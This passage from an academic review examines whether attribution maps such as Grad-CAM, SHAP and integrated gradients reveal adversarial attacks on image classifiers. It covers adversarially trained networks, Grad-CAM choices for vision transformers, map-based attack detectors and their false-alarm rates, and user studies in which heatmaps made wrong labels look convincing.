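so the limit also depends on the steepness of the activation function and on the distance from the baseline.

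However, a single layer cannot reproduce the switch in the two-pixel model, because its gradient is always a multiple of the same weights $w$. The map can become stronger or weaker, or change sign, but the relative sizes of the scores stay the same. In a deep network, the highlights can move because different neurons become active. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi also did not measure the curvature of their trained networks, so their experiments cannot confirm that lower curvature causes the effects they found.

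The experiments used convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a 10-class subset of ImageNet. Each network had an ordinary version, a version trained on PGD images, and a version trained on PGD images with a smoothing block added to the network. The block blurs the feature maps of an early layer, mixes them, and adds the result to the originals. All results are averages over 1,000 clean test images that the three versions classified correctly.

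The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if all pixels have the same absolute score and approaches 1 if a single pixel has the entire score. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the logits $z$ for perturbed images $x'$ that keep the label:

$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\Big\lVert\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\Big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

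The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant. A higher ROS means a less stable map.

| Dataset | Method | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarially trained | ROS, ordinary | ROS, adversarially trained | ROS, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | input gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
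| CIFAR-10 | input gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | input gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in every case. The effect was smallest on ImageNette, where the training also improved robustness the least. Accuracy on PGD images rose from 1.6% to 12.2% on ImageNette and from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10.

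ROS also worsened in every case, by 1% to 27%, yet the structural similarity between the maps of clean and noisy images improved. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi interpret this as a trade-off: adversarial training makes maps more stable relative to the input but less stable relative to the output. The definition of ROS, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, could produce much of this pattern. If noise changes an ordinary model's map by 4 units and its logits by 2, the ratio is 2. If the same noise changes an adversarially trained model's map by 3 units and its logits by 1, the ratio is 3, although the map has changed less. Sparsity also raises the ratio, because sparse maps contain many pixels with very small scores, and a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1.

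The improvement in structural similarity may also be partly an artefact of sparsity, since very small scores push the index towards 1. Singh and colleagues' house-number networks showed the opposite result when measured by top-$k$ overlap, but the perturbations targeted the maps instead of being Gaussian noise. Whether adversarial training stabilises maps therefore depends on both the perturbation and the measure.

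Other measures mostly favoured adversarial training. One test removed the pixels that integrated gradients scored highest and measured how much the model's performance fell. Adversarial training raised the score on this test from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it slightly on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.32 to 0.31. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi also asked 65 graduate students to rate, from 1 to 5, whether input gradient maps gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.1 for ordinary models, 3.0 for adversarially trained ones and 3.3 for those with smoothing. These ratings measure how convincing the maps looked, and a convincing map may not show how the model reached its decision.

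All of these perturbations preserved the label. A successful attack on an adversarially trained model usually has to be larger, and this can offset any gain in stability. If an attack closes a margin $m$ whose gradient is $\nabla m$, it needs a perturbation with a length of roughly $m/\lVert\nabla m\rVert$, as in a DeepFool step. By the curvature bound, with $K$ now limiting the Hessian of the margin, the relative change in the gradient is then at most about

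$$\frac{K\,m}{\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2}$$

In an invented example, an ordinary model has a margin of 4, a gradient norm of 20 and a $K$ of 100. An attack needs a perturbation of length 0.2, which can change the gradient by up to 100% of its size. An adversarially trained model might have a margin of 2, a gradient norm of 1 and a $K$ of 1. It withstands perturbations up to a length of about 2, but a perturbation of that length can change its gradient by up to 200%. Its maps would be more stable than the ordinary model's under small noise but could change more under a successful attack. An experiment should therefore compare models both at a fixed perturbation size and at the size that changes the label.

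### Training and architecture compared

How similar two networks' maps of clean images are seems to depend more on the networks' training than on their architecture. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) trained three convolutional architectures (PreActResNet-18, ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet) in four ways, two ordinary (with the Adam and SGD optimisers) and two adversarial (with FGSM and PGD). They made maps of clean test images from three datasets with six attribution methods and compared the maps of different networks using Spearman's rank correlation.

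Maps from the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks correlated more strongly with each other than maps from the two ordinarily trained networks did. Maps from ordinarily trained networks did not correlate strongly with maps from adversarially trained ones. When Santos and colleagues varied the architecture instead, networks trained with PGD still produced strongly correlated maps. For every method except Grad-CAM, maps correlated more strongly across architectures after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Their conclusion that similarly trained models have correlated maps regardless of architecture therefore applies mainly to adversarially trained models.

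The difference between the two kinds of training was greatest near the input. In integrated gradients computed for intermediate layers, the maps of ordinarily trained networks became much more alike with depth, and by the final block they were about as similar as those of adversarially trained networks. Santos and colleagues infer that adversarial training mainly affects the first layers. In a related test on CIFAR-10, they raised a network's accuracy on FGSM images to 36% by penalising large weights in only the first layer, compared with 11% to 18% when they penalised a later layer. Penalising the input gradient raised it to 51%.

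Santos and colleagues extend Etmann and colleagues' argument to explain the correlation. If two linear models are equally robust for an image $x$, then $x$ is the same distance from both decision boundaries, so the models' normalised maps have the same projection onto $x$. They conclude that the maps must be nearly the same. That follows only if the models are equally robust for enough different images to determine the maps in every direction. For the single image (1, 0), the weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both give a distance of 0.6, but the two maps have opposite signs at the second pixel and a cosine similarity of −0.28. The networks' similar average accuracy under attack doesn't rule out such cases.

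They also tested whether adversarial training makes the maps focus on the object. They outlined the object by hand in 1,200 images from STL-10, a dataset of 96×96-pixel photographs. Equal numbers of images came from three ranges of model confidence: below 50%, between 50% and 90%, and at least 90%. They then divided the average score inside the outline (the signal) by the average score outside it (the noise).

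PGD-trained networks had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than ordinarily trained ones with every method except guided backpropagation. In the example images for which Santos and colleagues plot integrated gradients scores, the largest difference was a lower score for the background rather than a higher score for the object. In the PGD-trained networks, the ratio rose significantly with confidence for input gradients, integrated gradients and gradient times input. Santos and colleagues take this as a sign that these three methods are the most reliable.

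This reasoning is partly circular. It uses attribution maps to conclude that adversarially trained networks rely on the object, but it also assumes that good networks rely on the object when deciding which attribution methods work. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their results might contradict those of Moayeri and colleagues, who found adversarially trained models more sensitive to the background than ordinary ones. They object that Moayeri and colleagues gave no estimates of uncertainty. Both findings could be correct, because a network that is sensitive to noise in the background need not give background pixels high scores in a clean image.

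Santos and colleagues mapped only clean images, so they didn't measure how an attack changes the maps. Their study is still relevant to how far such a measurement might generalise across networks. If two ordinarily trained networks already rank the pixels of a clean image differently, there is little reason to expect an attack to change both maps in the same way. Results may carry over more easily between adversarially trained networks, but none of these studies has tested that on adversarial images.

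### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

For vision transformers, different implementations of Grad-CAM can produce different maps for the same image and network. Grad-CAM needs feature maps with a height and a width, which convolutional networks have. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers. It usually adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and supplies the final prediction. In every layer, self-attention mixes information between the tokens.

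Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identify six places in each layer from which an implementation can take the values that replace the feature maps. Examples are the tokens before self-attention, the attention weights themselves and the tokens at the end of the layer. For values $F_{ik}$, where $i$ is the token and $k$ the channel, there are then two ways to calculate the channel weights. One averages the gradients over the $N-1$ patch tokens, and the other uses only the gradient at the class token, which is token 1:

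$$\tilde\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial F_{ik}},\qquad \hat\alpha_k=\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial F_{1k}}$$

A map weighted by the class token's gradients can highlight different patches from one weighted by the averaged patch gradients. Suppose two patches have channel values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Class token gradients of (1, −1) give the map (1, 0), which highlights the first patch, while averaged patch gradients of (−0.2, 0.4) give the map (0, 0.4), which highlights the second.

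ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so six places and two kinds of weights already give 144 versions of the map. Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a photograph of a terrier that the network had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost like the inverse of the dog. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. With averaged patch gradients, the last layer's map could be nearly blank, because only the class token goes on to the classifier, so changing the patch tokens at that point doesn't affect the output.

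Nearly blank maps can be especially misleading in a comparison of clean and adversarial images. Rescaling can turn tiny numerical errors in these maps into bright spots, which may move under any perturbation.

Many papers that apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers do not give enough detail to identify the version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to these models. Of these, 101 cited only the original method or others designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no source for the method. Only 26 justified their adaptation or referred to earlier work that had applied Grad-CAM to transformers. The sample comes from a few publishers and an April 2026 search, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

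An experimenter comparing clean and adversarial maps on a transformer should choose the layer, the place within it and the weights before looking at the results. These choices allow more than a hundred versions of the map, so it would otherwise be easy to find one in which an attack appears to move the highlight and another in which it appears not to.

Some models that combine images and text have cross-attention layers, in which text tokens draw information from image tokens. Each word can then have its own map, which adds the choice of which word to examine. In Wall and colleagues' example, both the word and the layer substantially affected which region stood out.

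Most of the measurements on adversarial images come from convolutional networks, including those of ML-LOO on a ResNet and a DenseNet. For vision transformers, Wu and colleagues measured how well attention patterns identify attacks, and Su and Luo measured the ratio of positive to negative evidence. Pesce and colleagues measured the difference between paired maps, but their attack was designed to keep the label. None of them measured how a transformer's clean and adversarial maps for the same class differ when the attack changes the label. There is even less evidence for models that combine images and text, where Hu and colleagues' comparison consists of selected pictures.

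## Whether a detector or a person can recognise an attack from the map

A detector in use receives one image at a time and has no clean original to compare it with. Suppose an attack raises the dispersion of every image's map by 0.1, while dispersion varies between clean images with a standard deviation of 1. A paired comparison would find the increase in every pair, and a population comparison with 10,000 images in each group would clearly show that the averages differ. But if the values are normally distributed, a detector that used only one map's dispersion would have an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing.

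Even a detector that recognises attacks may not show why the model made the error, because an unusual texture could reveal an attack without having caused the wrong label.

### SHAP signatures

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained a detector on thousands of labelled examples to make up for the missing original image. They applied SHAP to the neurons of the network's penultimate layer instead of the pixels, because these neurons represent high-level features. Each neuron receives one score per class, and together the scores form the image's signature. The CIFAR-10 network, a 56-layer ResNet, has 64 such neurons and 10 classes, so its signatures contain 640 scores, while the MNIST network's contain 1,280. The detector, a small neural network with three hidden layers, learns to separate clean signatures from adversarial ones.

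One example from Fidel and colleagues suggests how a signature alone could reveal an attack. In clean images of cars, about five neurons stood out. After a PGD attack made the classifier label a car as a cat, two of the five still stood out, along with some neurons typical of cats. They suspect that the attack replaced features that small perturbations easily change and left the more robust ones unchanged, but they call this speculation.

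The detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When each attack in turn was left out of the training data and used to test the detector, the AUCs were about the same, at 0.965 and 0.973.

The second test is less demanding than it sounds, because Fidel and colleagues removed only one combination of algorithm and distance at a time. A detector tested on the $L_2$ version of an attack could have trained on its $L_\infty$ version. PGD and BIM also count as separate attacks, although they are closely related. In a harder test, ML-LOO was trained on C&W alone and did much worse on FGSM and PGD.

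The detector may also be recognising misclassification in general. The network classified 93.39% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the detector's test included exactly 9,339 clean images, so the researchers seem to have left out the clean images that the network misclassified. If so, the network was wrong about every adversarial image in the test and none of the clean ones.

It is also unclear how much SHAP contributes. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations. If the signature explains the logits, the score of neuron $i$ for class $j$ is simply

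$$\phi_{ij}=w_{ij}\,(a_i-\bar a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar a_i$ its average over a set of reference images and $w_{ij}$ its weight for the class. A neuron with an average activation of 0.5, a present activation of 1.5, and weights of 2 for "cat" and −1 for "automobile" scores 2 and −1. The weights are the same for every image, so the 640 scores contain no more information than the 64 activations. A detector trained directly on the activations might do equally well, but Fidel and colleagues did not report this comparison. The relation is less simple if they explained the probabilities instead.

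### NoiseCAM and the comparison with random noise

In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) included a control that most studies of detectors lack. For each adversarial ImageNet photograph, they made a second version with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the adversarial perturbation. They also scaled the perturbations to between a quarter and four times their original strength. For every convolutional layer of VGG-16, they then measured the cosine similarity between the Grad-CAM maps of each altered image and its original.

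Adversarial perturbations and noise both changed the maps, especially in the deeper layers. The adversarial perturbations changed them more, and the noise rarely changed the label. Perturbations at a quarter of their original strength altered the maps more than those at two or four times that strength.

Tan and colleagues also counted a layer as "compromised" when an attack changed its map by more than the median change under noise. The weakest attacks compromised a layer about 40% of the time, and strong attacks did so 80% of the time. Noise alone produces a change above that median half the time, so only the rate for strong attacks is evidence of an effect beyond that of noise.

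To use this difference without the clean original, they had to estimate the original from the suspicious image:

1. Compress the image with principal component analysis, keeping 99% of its information, to obtain an approximately clean version.
2. Subtract this version from the image to estimate the noise.
3. Add random noise with the same mean and standard deviation to the cleaned version, at least 50 times.
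4. Measure how much the random noise changes the Grad-CAM map of one sensitive layer.
5. Flag the original image if its map differs by more than random noise would explain.

They found this procedure unreliable. One possible reason is that compression also removes fine detail from the photograph, so the "noise" in step 2 includes that detail.

The alternative they propose, NoiseCAM, needs no estimate of the original. It combines two variants of Grad-CAM in an early layer. One gives each feature map $A^k$ a single weight $w_k$, and the other weights every position by its own gradient $g^k_{ij}$. NoiseCAM subtracts the position weights from the single weight:

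$$M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\big(w_k-\max(0,g^k_{ij})\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In an invented example, one feature map has an activation of 1 at three positions, gradients of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and a single weight of 0.4. The resulting map is (0, 0.3, 0.4), so it highlights places where a learned pattern is active but hardly supports the predicted class. NoiseCAM flags the image if the highlights form more than three clusters.

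In Tan and colleagues' example, NoiseCAM produced a blank map for a photograph of a space shuttle and for the same photograph with Gaussian noise, but scattered highlights for the adversarial version, which was labelled "lampshade". They conclude that NoiseCAM responds strongly to adversarial perturbations and not at all to random noise. In their larger test, it caught more attacks than the procedure that estimates the original and had higher overall accuracy, but its true-negative rate was lower, so it must have flagged some clean or noisy images.

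The noise also differed from the perturbations in its spatial pattern, which could explain the result. The paper notes that the perturbations tend to form clusters with a certain pattern, while Gaussian noise covers the image evenly. A method that counts clusters may respond to that pattern even when it doesn't mislead the network. A better control would add a perturbation computed for a different photograph and keep only the cases where the label stays the same.

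All the attacks came from DLFuzz, a testing tool that looks for perturbations that both mislead the network and activate as many neurons as possible. Activating many neurons could by itself cause unusual activity in the early layers. Other attacks aren't designed to do this, so NoiseCAM might respond to them less.

### A detector for drone cameras

In *A Novel Adversarial Detection Method for UAV Vision Systems via Attribution Maps* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier to distinguish the attribution maps of adversarial images from those of clean images. They intended the detector for drones but tested it on ImageNet. They compared CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

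The detector was trained on maps of clean photographs and C&W images. The test used 10,000 other photographs and versions of them altered by C&W, BIM, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. An EfficientNet-B0 detector had an average accuracy of 94.06% for CAM, 99.38% for guided Grad-CAM and 99.56% for guided backpropagation. A 50-layer ResNet gave 93.03% for CAM and 99.58% for guided backpropagation.

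CAM came last even though its maps had the largest numerical difference between clean and adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of difference is a poor guide to which maps are useful for detection.

The detector succeeds with guided backpropagation even though Gu and Tresp saw no difference between its maps before and after an attack. Zhang and colleagues, however, saw the object's contours break up in the adversarial maps. Guided backpropagation largely reconstructs the input image, so it may reproduce the perturbation along with the object. The detector could then be recognising the perturbation itself rather than a change in how the network classifies the image.

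The choice of clean images supports this interpretation. Zhang and colleagues apparently used every photograph in their part of the ImageNet validation set, including those that the network misclassified. Standard ImageNet classifiers misclassify roughly a quarter of these photographs, so the network probably got about 2,500 of the 10,000 clean test images wrong. A detector with an accuracy above 99% can't have flagged most of them as attacks. Misclassification alone therefore doesn't explain the detector's success, and the disturbance is a likely cause. A test with random noise would help to check this, but the experiments did not include one.

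The detector also seems to rely on sharp contours. Some of the clean photographs it wrongly flagged had blurred contours, and some of the adversarial images it missed still had clear ones. Pictures from a moving drone are often blurred, so the detector's false-positive rate could be higher in its intended use than on ImageNet.

If this interpretation is correct, the detector can recognise an attack from a map that explains very little about the network's choice. A guided backpropagation map that would look much the same for "bee eater" and "lorikeet" can't show why the network chose one over the other.

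### False alarms when attacks are rare

Tests of detectors often use about as many adversarial images as clean ones. Fidel and colleagues, for example, tested on 7,995 adversarial and 9,339 clean CIFAR-10 images. If adversarial images make up a share $\pi$ of all the images a detector receives, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

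where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When ML-LOO had trained on C&W images, it detected 72% of DeepFool images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose that it now checks 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. It flags 72 of the adversarial images and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 72 of 1,071 alarms (6.7%) are correct.

| Adversarial images | Share of alarms that are correct |
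|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% |

If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half of the alarms to be correct. At that rate, a test with 10,000 clean images would produce about seven false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely.

More accurate detectors would also raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If one image in 1,000 were an attack and the guided backpropagation detector made errors on 0.44% of both clean and adversarial images, 18% of its alarms would be correct. Fidel and colleagues emphasise that their detector catches a high share of most attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same rate of attack, only 2% of its alarms would be correct even if it caught every adversarial image.

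Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Running a second automatic check on 1% of images may take little computation, but a drone that abandons its task at every alarm would not be much use.

Among the recent studies of vision transformers, the one by Wu and colleagues comes closest to testing a usable detector. Su and Luo's AUCs require the clean original of each attacked image, which a detector in use would not have.

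Attackers who take the map into account can weaken or remove the difference, as Yang and colleagues found with their own detector. Fidel and colleagues leave testing against such attackers to future work, and the NoiseCAM and drone experiments don't include it.

### What people see in the maps

In *SoK*, Bhusal and colleagues asked two security experts to interpret the input gradient and integrated gradients maps of a clean picture of a bird and of its adversarial version, labelled "cat". One expert saw little difference. The other noticed that the coloured pixels were concentrated in the clean map and scattered in the adversarial one. Both criticised the maps, and one said they would need validation before anyone based a decision on them. Two people and one pair of images are too few to show how well experts recognise attacks in general, and the interviews did not test whether either expert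 could classify an unlabelled map.

A much larger experiment tested whether maps help people notice a wrong label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, recruited 320 lay participants and 11 experts. About half the lay participants judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

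The participants saw an image, the label chosen by a 34-layer ResNet, and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was correct. Before each question, they also read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical examples of it. They did not know that some of the images were adversarial. Each lay participant belonged to one of five groups, which differed in what else they saw:

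- nothing else
- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which marks a small part of the image that strongly supports the predicted class
- a heatmap of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate network without using the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the image, according to the classifier's last convolutional layer (the "nearest neighbours").

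Nguyen and colleagues also tried input gradient and SHAP maps in a pilot study, but dropped them because they found them too noisy to be useful to people. Maps that suit a detector don't necessarily suit a person, because a detector can compute statistics from maps that a person finds unreadable.

For each dataset, the study used 150 correctly classified photographs, 150 naturally misclassified ones and 150 adversarial images. A PGD attack produced the adversarial images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. Weaker attacks mostly lost their effect when the images were saved as JPEG files. The table shows how often the lay participants judged the ImageNet labels correctly. For misclassified and adversarial images, the correct answer was always to reject the label.

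| What participants saw besides the confidence | Correctly classified | Naturally misclassified | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% | 60.8% | 71.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 74.8% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 75.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues report the 75.1% figure. The other four figures in the last column follow from the accuracies and numbers of trials in their appendix. The unaltered photographs included unusually many difficult cases, such as correct labels with low confidence and wrong labels with high confidence, so accuracy would be higher on an ordinary selection. The researchers estimate 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap.

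People rejected most of the adversarial labels without any map. A small perturbation doesn't change what a person sees, so someone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can often reject the label by looking at the bird. The maps should therefore be compared with the 71% in the first row, which Grad-CAM did not improve on.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that nearest neighbours help people reject adversarial labels more than any attribution map they tested, but the evidence is weak. Each figure in the last column is based on 300 to 345 judgements and has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so even the gap between 71.0% and 75.1% could easily be due to chance. The gap between nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation is only 0.3 points.

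Results from the experts, who were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, are also inconclusive. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 32 of 46 adversarial images correctly (70%), and the six who used nearest neighbours judged 47 of 64 correctly (73%). The gap was larger on unaltered photographs, at 67% with Grad-CAM and 78% with nearest neighbours.

#### Why a heatmap can make a wrong label persuasive

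In Nguyen and colleagues' adversarial images, the wrong label was often close to the right one. For example, the network labelled a bee eater a "lorikeet" and a collie a "Shetland sheepdog". The heatmaps highlighted parts of the main object, which Nguyen and colleagues observe made the wrong label look convincing. A participant who sees the bird highlighted may take this as a sign that the network recognised it correctly.

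The heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was correct. This can happen under attack, as in Kotyan and Vargas's PGD images, where the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class stayed on the object while the network's label changed. Someone who checks only whether the map highlights a sensible place will miss such an attack.

The nearest neighbours gave participants something to compare the image with. Lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack, so participants who saw three pictures of lorikeets could spot the error. The comparison helps only if the person can see the difference between the classes. With the dogs, the nearest neighbours often showed an almost identical breed, which made the wrong label more believable.

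The dog photographs provide stronger evidence that explanations can mislead. By the same calculation as for ImageNet, participants who saw only the confidence score rejected 68% of the adversarial labels, compared with 65% for those shown Grad-CAM, 59% for Extremal Perturbation and about 58% for nearest neighbours. A gap of about 10 points is harder to attribute to chance, but the results are less certain than the number of judgements suggests because each participant judged several images. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the heatmaps often marked a broad region, such as a dog's face or belly, without singling out a feature that distinguishes one breed from another.

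The heatmap made without the classifier contained no information about the network's decision, yet participants who saw it rejected about 67% of the adversarial dog labels, nearly as many as those who saw only the confidence score. The researchers think that the heatmap's poor quality made people more suspicious. This group also rejected the most labels on unaltered photographs, including correct ones, so a high rejection rate on adversarial images can come from general distrust rather than recognition of the attack.

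Common automatic tests of attribution maps would not reveal the problem. They measure how well a map's highlight matches a box a person drew around the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that, for correctly classified photographs, these scores correlated at most 0.22 with how accurately people judged the labels. A highlight that covers the whole bee eater would score well, but it doesn't show what made the network prefer "lorikeet".
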